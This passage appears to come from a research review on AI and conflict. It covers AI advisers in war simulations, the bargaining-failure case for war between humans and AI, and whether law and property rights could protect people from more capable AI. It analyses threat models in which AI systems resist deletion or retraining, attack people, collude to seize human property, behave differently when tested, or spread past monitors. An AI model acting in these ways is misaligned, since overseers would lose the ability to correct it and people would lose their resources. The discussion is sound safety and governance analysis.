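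"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he worries that AI already helps human strategists think through their options. An AI adviser that never suggests a concession could escalate a crisis even if a person makes every decision. Governments could test for this by presenting a model with crises in which a small concession is clearly the best choice.

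### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether the risk of catastrophe from civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states might be within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power conflict.

Smaller wars can draw in great powers. Kempkey and colleagues estimate this danger by multiplying how often such wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often the fighting then threatens to escalate, and how often diplomacy fails to calm it. With invented figures, if great powers take opposite sides in 20% of wars, 5% of those wars threaten to escalate, and diplomacy fails in 10% of those cases, one war in 1,000 leads to a great-power war. If faster weapons and convincing fake videos made diplomacy fail 20% of the time, the risk would double, even though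 diplomacy would still usually work.

The Cold War's proxy wars never became a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to direct communication and to having hours to make decisions, and they worry that AI could remove that time. Smaller wars let great powers test AI weapons, which could speed up an arms race.

They think such wars would probably also make catastrophic terrorism more harmful, because fighters learn skills they can use elsewhere. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the rise in attacks began before those reports. The argument that smaller wars could make people lose control of AI is more speculative. A desperate government that could get a powerful enough AI system might deploy it despite its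 unreliability, or let it take over work that officials can no longer do.

Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they cannot say whether the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of it. Their probability ratings cover whether a risk would rise, but not by how much. They make a reasonable case for more research, but not yet for treating the two risks as similar.

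### War between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems with their own goals. He argues that bargaining with AI of roughly human-level power would be unusually likely to fail.

Humans and AI systems would find it hard to estimate each other's strength. Scores on multiple-choice tests are weak evidence of who would win a war, and there would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. AI systems might also analyse the evidence very differently from people. Human leaders might assume that AI would always obey, feel certain of victory, and see no reason to negotiate.

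Power could also shift quickly, especially if AI systems improved themselves. Some of the most important bargains would themselves shift power. An AI would become stronger if people allowed it to improve itself, and weaker if it accepted an off switch. Either side might therefore refuse a concession that looked reasonable today because it would weaken that side in later negotiations.

Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes hold back by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. Examples are a coastline, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game:

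| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights without limits |
|---|---|---|
| You limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| You fight without limits | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if you think the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Shared customs can create that confidence, but AI systems might have no civilians or cities for us to spare in exchange for their sparing ours. Their data centres might even be inside human cities.

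He suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and encouraging trade between humans and AI systems. More unusually, he suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, or a role in democratic government. The last two ideas could make war easier to limit or avoid, but they would also give AI systems power that people might never get back.

Goldstein may overstate the information problem. People can run an AI through thousands of simulated crises and study its internal workings, which they could never do with a foreign leader. This would help a great deal unless the AI recognised the tests and behaved differently in them. It is also far from certain that AI systems would form a single side, since they might have different goals and many could work with people against the others. His argument is therefore a reason to expect bargaining to fail if people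 and AI systems come into conflict, but it isn't evidence that they will.

The argument also does not extend to superintelligence, as Goldstein recognises, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power grows. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war and would lose 1% of the stake by fighting, it would refuse any deal that gave it less than 98%. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 2%. That might be enough to live well on if AI had made the world enormously richer, but people would have no way to make the AI keep its side of the deal.

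## Whether law would protect people from more capable AI systems

Weak people usually rely on the law to protect them from stronger ones. A pensioner keeps his savings even though many of his neighbours could overpower him, and a small firm can collect a debt from a large one. Whether the law could also protect people living among more capable AI systems, each pursuing its own aims, depends on why the strong obey the law.

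### Hanson's case for shared law

The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had just attended a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important to give future robots the right values. Hanson compared the problem to choosing a new country to live in. People would want a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and live without much fear of robbery. Few would look for a country whose inhabitants were weak and stupid, or choose one by studying surveys of its inhabitants' values.

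As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks people should want them to be as capable as possible, because more capable robots will be better trading partners. Both sides need only accept the same law for settling disputes. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have little work to offer and will be more like retirees. They will depend on robots respecting their property, and Hanson expects their "retirement income" to support them comfortably. For example, if AI made the economy 40 times larger and people owned 5% of it, their property would produce twice as much as the whole economy does today.

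That income might not buy everything people need. Another of Hanson's posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, lists being outbid by the rich as a fear that remains even if peace holds. People with twice today's income could buy more manufactured goods but still lose their farmland to AI systems that outbid them.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that, in principle, an AI that wanted people to do well would be far better than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could agree and still prefer to rely on law if nobody knows how to build such an AI.

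### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

In a follow-up post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson gives several reasons why people don't rob retirees, who could hardly fight back. The robbery would be hard to organise, and everyone who joined in would worry about which group would be next. Retirees also have friends and relatives throughout society, who would hear about the plan early and resist it. Hanson expects robots to leave people alone for the same reasons, as long as they gain power gradually, live and work among people, and share one system of law with them.

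*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, argues that law works because most people side with whoever is attacked, so anyone who proposes robbing a minority risks punishment before enough others have joined. Weingast explains limits on rulers in much the same way.

Suppose ten AI systems each own 9.5% of the world's wealth and people own the other 5%. If the ten divided people's property equally, each would gain 0.5% and own 10%. But the robbery would set a precedent, and an AI that became the next victim would lose all 10%. If each AI thought the robbery gave it more than a 5% chance of being next, it would do better to leave people alone, even if it cared nothing about them.

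An obvious dividing line between people and AI systems would weaken this protection. Each AI might expect the others to target only people, so it would have less fear of being next. The reply to Hanson therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human–machine combinations, with trade and friendships between them, and warns against separate laws for people and AI. The protection also fails if one AI, or a few that can easily coordinate, is stronger than everyone else combined.

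### Contract and property rights for AI systems

The law today treats an AI system as its owner's property. *AI rights for human safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that this makes conflict more likely. A company has good reason to delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and a capable AI has good reason to prevent that. The article represents their choices with invented payoffs:

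| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Some obvious legal remedies don't help. Threatening to punish the AI would add little deterrence, because it already expects people to delete it. People could give it a right not to be deleted, but could not credibly promise to respect that right later. A contract never to attack each other would not help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

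Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts instead. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use freely. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and the two sides can make many of them. In the article's example of a simple sale, an enforceable contract raises each side's payoff by 2 compared with no deal. An AI that leaves people alone gets 2,000 less than it would from a successful surprise attack, so it would need 1,000 such deals to make up the difference. Salib and Goldstein think contract rights could lead to many billions of deals. But with these payoffs, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

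AI systems would also need the right to sue people who harmed them and the right to own property, since otherwise their owners could confiscate whatever they earned. Corporations already have all these rights. A court can fine an AI that owns property, so giving AI systems rights also makes it easier to enforce duties against them.

The proposal is meant for AI of roughly human ability, within wide margins. Salib and Goldstein concede that the most powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in attacking them. They think AI may reach that point later than many expect, because of comparative advantage. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would rather pay a person $50 to repair a pump than spend half an hour repairing it, even if the AI is better at the job.

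### An AI that needs nothing from people

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports similar rights. Barnett gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it is about as capable as a person, theft could get it shut down, so it will get more paperclips by buying or manufacturing them legally than by stealing them.

In a comment under the essay, Barnett extends the argument to AI that no longer needs people. He argues that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm them. His example is hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone else's goals today. If they controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

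Barnett anticipates the objection that AI could harm people without hostility, as people harm wild animals by clearing forests. He expects AI to treat people better than people treat wild animals, because people can negotiate and keep agreements, and may be able to enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt a norm of protecting less capable agents, since each system could one day be weaker than its successors.

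Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that an AI indifferent to people would not leave them even a tiny share of resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting all the Sun's light for its own use would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth's portion. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

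Yudkowsky also argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but often gained more by taking their land. The person who repairs pumps for $50 could lose his living if the land that feeds him would earn the AI more as a solar farm.

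Barnett and Yudkowsky could both be right about motives. An AI might have no reason to fight people but still want the land they live on, though only if its goals kept giving it uses for more resources. Yudkowsky expects this because developers keep building more ambitious systems, which can solve harder problems and earn more money. That is a good reason to expect some AI systems to be ambitious, but not all of them.

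Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to Barnett in the comments, argues that AI systems could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. They could stop recognising people as owners while still enforcing contracts and property rights among themselves. In the example with ten AI systems, each system's fear of being robbed next might prevent this. But if the systems could make binding promises to one another, they could remove that fear by promising to stop after robbing people.

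Byrnes also thinks human law works partly because almost everyone wants to fit in and follow the rules, so police and courts deal with only a few determined cheats. If most AI systems lacked that motive, AI police and judges might cheat too. Barnett replies that people mostly learned these norms because cheating tends to fail, and he expects rational AI systems to learn them for the same reason. Even if he is right, AI systems would learn not to cheat parties who can punish them, but people may no longer be able to punish them.

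### Unequal groups in court

Courts have sometimes protected people against a much stronger group. In 1772 an English court freed James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner had put him on a ship to sell him in Jamaica. In 1879 a US federal judge ordered the army to release Standing Bear, a Ponca chief whom soldiers had arrested after he left his assigned territory to bury his son. Both cases relied on habeas corpus, a procedure that requires a jailer to justify holding someone. In Standing Bear's case, the government argued that a Native American could not use it, but the judge ruled that he was a "person" under the law.

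In 1985 the Australian state of Queensland passed a law to extinguish Torres Strait Islanders' claim to their island, Mer. Australia's High Court struck the law down in 1988 because it conflicted with a national ban on racial discrimination, and in 1992 the court recognised the islanders' ownership.

Other groups got much less protection. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia defied the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. Within a few years the federal government forced most of the Cherokee to move west, and thousands died. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with the Kiowa by opening their land to settlers without the required consent.

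These cases partly support Hanson. Somerset and Standing Bear used a right that the stronger group also wanted, and the people of Mer relied on a rule against treating one race's property differently from another's. The Cherokee and the Kiowa relied on treaties that covered only them, so breaking those treaties did not endanger anyone else's property.

But the stronger side also lost little by freeing a few prisoners, while Georgia wanted a large territory where prospectors had found gold. Slavery continued in Britain's colonies for another 60 years after Somerset's victory. And the winners had allies among the stronger group, including abolitionists in Somerset's case and the general who was holding Standing Bear. AI systems might have no such sympathy for people.

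*Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests studying hated minorities and criminals, because compassion protects them less than it protects retirees. Its author suspects that even these groups fare much better with law than without it, but has not looked into it closely. A few famous cases suggest that law protects the weak best when protecting them requires little of the strong and the strong depend on the same rule, but these cases can't show how often law protects the weak.

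### Mohseni's model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a harder test than avoiding war. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point, which could be much worse than life before AI. The model has three main quantities:

- Independence (θ) is the share of its full productivity that the AI would keep without people's help. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
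- The cost people can impose (γ) is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a share of what it could produce with all the world's resources.
- Alignment (α) is the weight the AI gives to people's well-being compared with its own goal. At 0 it is indifferent to them.

Before AI, people have all the world's resources. Suppose AI makes the resources they hold four times as productive. They would then need only a quarter of the world's resources to be as well off as before. If productivity rises by a factor of s, they need 1/s of the resources.

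Now suppose the AI is indifferent to people. If it agrees to leave them a share x, it keeps 1 − x and, with their help, uses it at full productivity. If bargaining fails, it has all the resources but produces only θ of the full output, and the conflict costs it γ. It therefore prefers a deal only when:

1 − x > θ − γ, which means x < 1 − θ + γ

This assumes that people's share is large enough to sustain the workers and institutions the AI relies on. With productivity four times higher, people need 25%:

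| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Most the AI would leave people | Can people be as well off as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% | No |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 30% | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Nothing | No |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% | Yes |

If the AI is fully independent and indifferent, people can get their quarter only if they can make it lose more than a quarter of its full output.

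Even then they may not get it, because the table shows the most the AI would agree to give them, and they could get less depending on bargaining power. Mohseni measures people's well-being as 1 − e^(−s·x), which is 0.63 before AI. Suppose a failed bargain would cut that in half. An AI with all the bargaining power could then offer people about 9.5% of the resources, which would leave them no worse off than if they refused. In the last row of the table, they would end up half as well off as before AI, even though the AI would have given them almost 30% rather than have no deal.

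Greater capability increases the AI's output by the same proportion with or without a deal, so it does not change the limit directly. But it makes any fixed amount of damage a smaller share of that output. If people can destroy 30 units of output and the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.3. If the AI becomes able to produce 200, γ falls to 0.15, which is too little to secure a quarter of the resources. If people's resources also became twice as productive again, people would need only 12.5% of the resources, and a γ of 0.15 would be enough.

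### How much the AI would have to care

If the AI is independent and people can impose no cost on it, only alignment can protect them. Suppose the AI could produce 10 units of whatever it wants with all the resources. Leaving people a quarter costs it 2.5 units and gives them 0.63 units of well-being. The AI prefers to do this only if:

0.63 × α > 2.5 × (1 − α)

So α has to be above about 0.8, or above about 0.98 if the AI could produce 100 units. The exact numbers depend on how one measures the two benefits, but in any fixed units the required α approaches 1 if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's.

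Mohseni concludes that law cannot replace alignment once people have lost their leverage. Contract and property rights keep the peace only while the AI gains more from trade than from taking everything. If another AI enforces the law, people's safety depends on how much that AI cares about them. A rule built into the AI would be a form of alignment.

That is a strong reply to Hanson if all AI systems act as one, as they do in most of the model, but it is less convincing if several act separately. In the example with ten AI systems, the risk to each system's own property works like a penalty that people don't have to impose.

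### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves the limits on what people can get, but assumes the changes that would push people below them. As AI becomes more capable, he assumes that it will:

- depend less on people
- lose less, relative to its output, when bargaining fails
- have more bargaining power
- be able to leave people worse off if they refuse a deal.

The requirement for almost perfect alignment also depends on the AI having goals that it can never fully satisfy.

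The assumption about independence is plausible in the long run, but it requires machines that can run the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories. Until then people would keep some leverage, and Mohseni acknowledges that new kinds of human work might keep appearing. It is harder to say how fast people would lose the ability to harm AI systems. People might still be able to cut off a data centre's electricity, but that would do less harm to an AI with its own power plants and copies in many countries.

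Growth could reduce the resources needed to satisfy people. If people's resources became more productive as fast as the AI became more capable, the alignment required by Mohseni's formula would stay well below 1. He replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts they need only up to a point.

He also accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, people would lose nothing when bargaining failed. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI would want those resources. It could take them without violence by outbidding people for land and energy, which Hanson's law would permit.

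### A mixed population of AI systems

Competition between AI systems would help people get a better price for their work, but only up to what that work is worth. If an AI could keep 80% of its productivity without people, rival systems would bid people's share up to at most 20%, less than the 25% they need. Competition between people would push the price down, because if an AI can buy the same labour from any of several groups, each group gets no more than it would get without a deal. The owners of a chip factory that the AI could not replace might do very well while almost everyone else became poorer.

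Competition could also favour misaligned AI systems. Mohseni supposes that AI systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If aligned systems leave people 25% of their resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing, the misaligned systems spread unless penalties take at least 25% of their resources on average. Suppose monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 40% of their resources. The average penalty is then 20%, so those systems spread. Taking 60% would raise the average to 30% and stop them from spreading while they were rare.

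Monitors that are AI systems from the same population become less reliable as misaligned systems spread through it. With the 60% penalty, misaligned systems would die out if they started below about 17% of the population and take over if they started above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. A single generous AI would not be enough either, because it would keep less for itself and the others would outgrow it.

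This conflicts with the advice in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* to create as many different kinds of AI as possible. Variety makes it harder for AI systems to unite against people, but it also produces more variants for competition to select from, including selfish ones. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether AI systems punish one another for robbing people. They would have a reason to do so if they saw an attack on anyone's property as a threat to their own. But companies now train many AI systems in similar ways and run many copies of each, so these systems may find it easier to act together than the ten rivals in the example.

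Law therefore seems likely to protect people while AI systems still need them or have reason to fear them. It would probably protect people from much more capable systems only if several of those systems were rivals of similar strength and relied on the same property law as people. Two systems that could trust each other completely would have little need for that law.

People would have the most influence over that law while they could still halt the development of more capable AI, and Mohseni recommends securing commitments from AI systems then. A later promise would have the same commitment problem as a rising state's promise. People could also record human and AI property in the same registries and settle disputes about it in the same courts. An AI that tried to cancel people's titles would then have to attack a system that other AI systems used to protect their own property.
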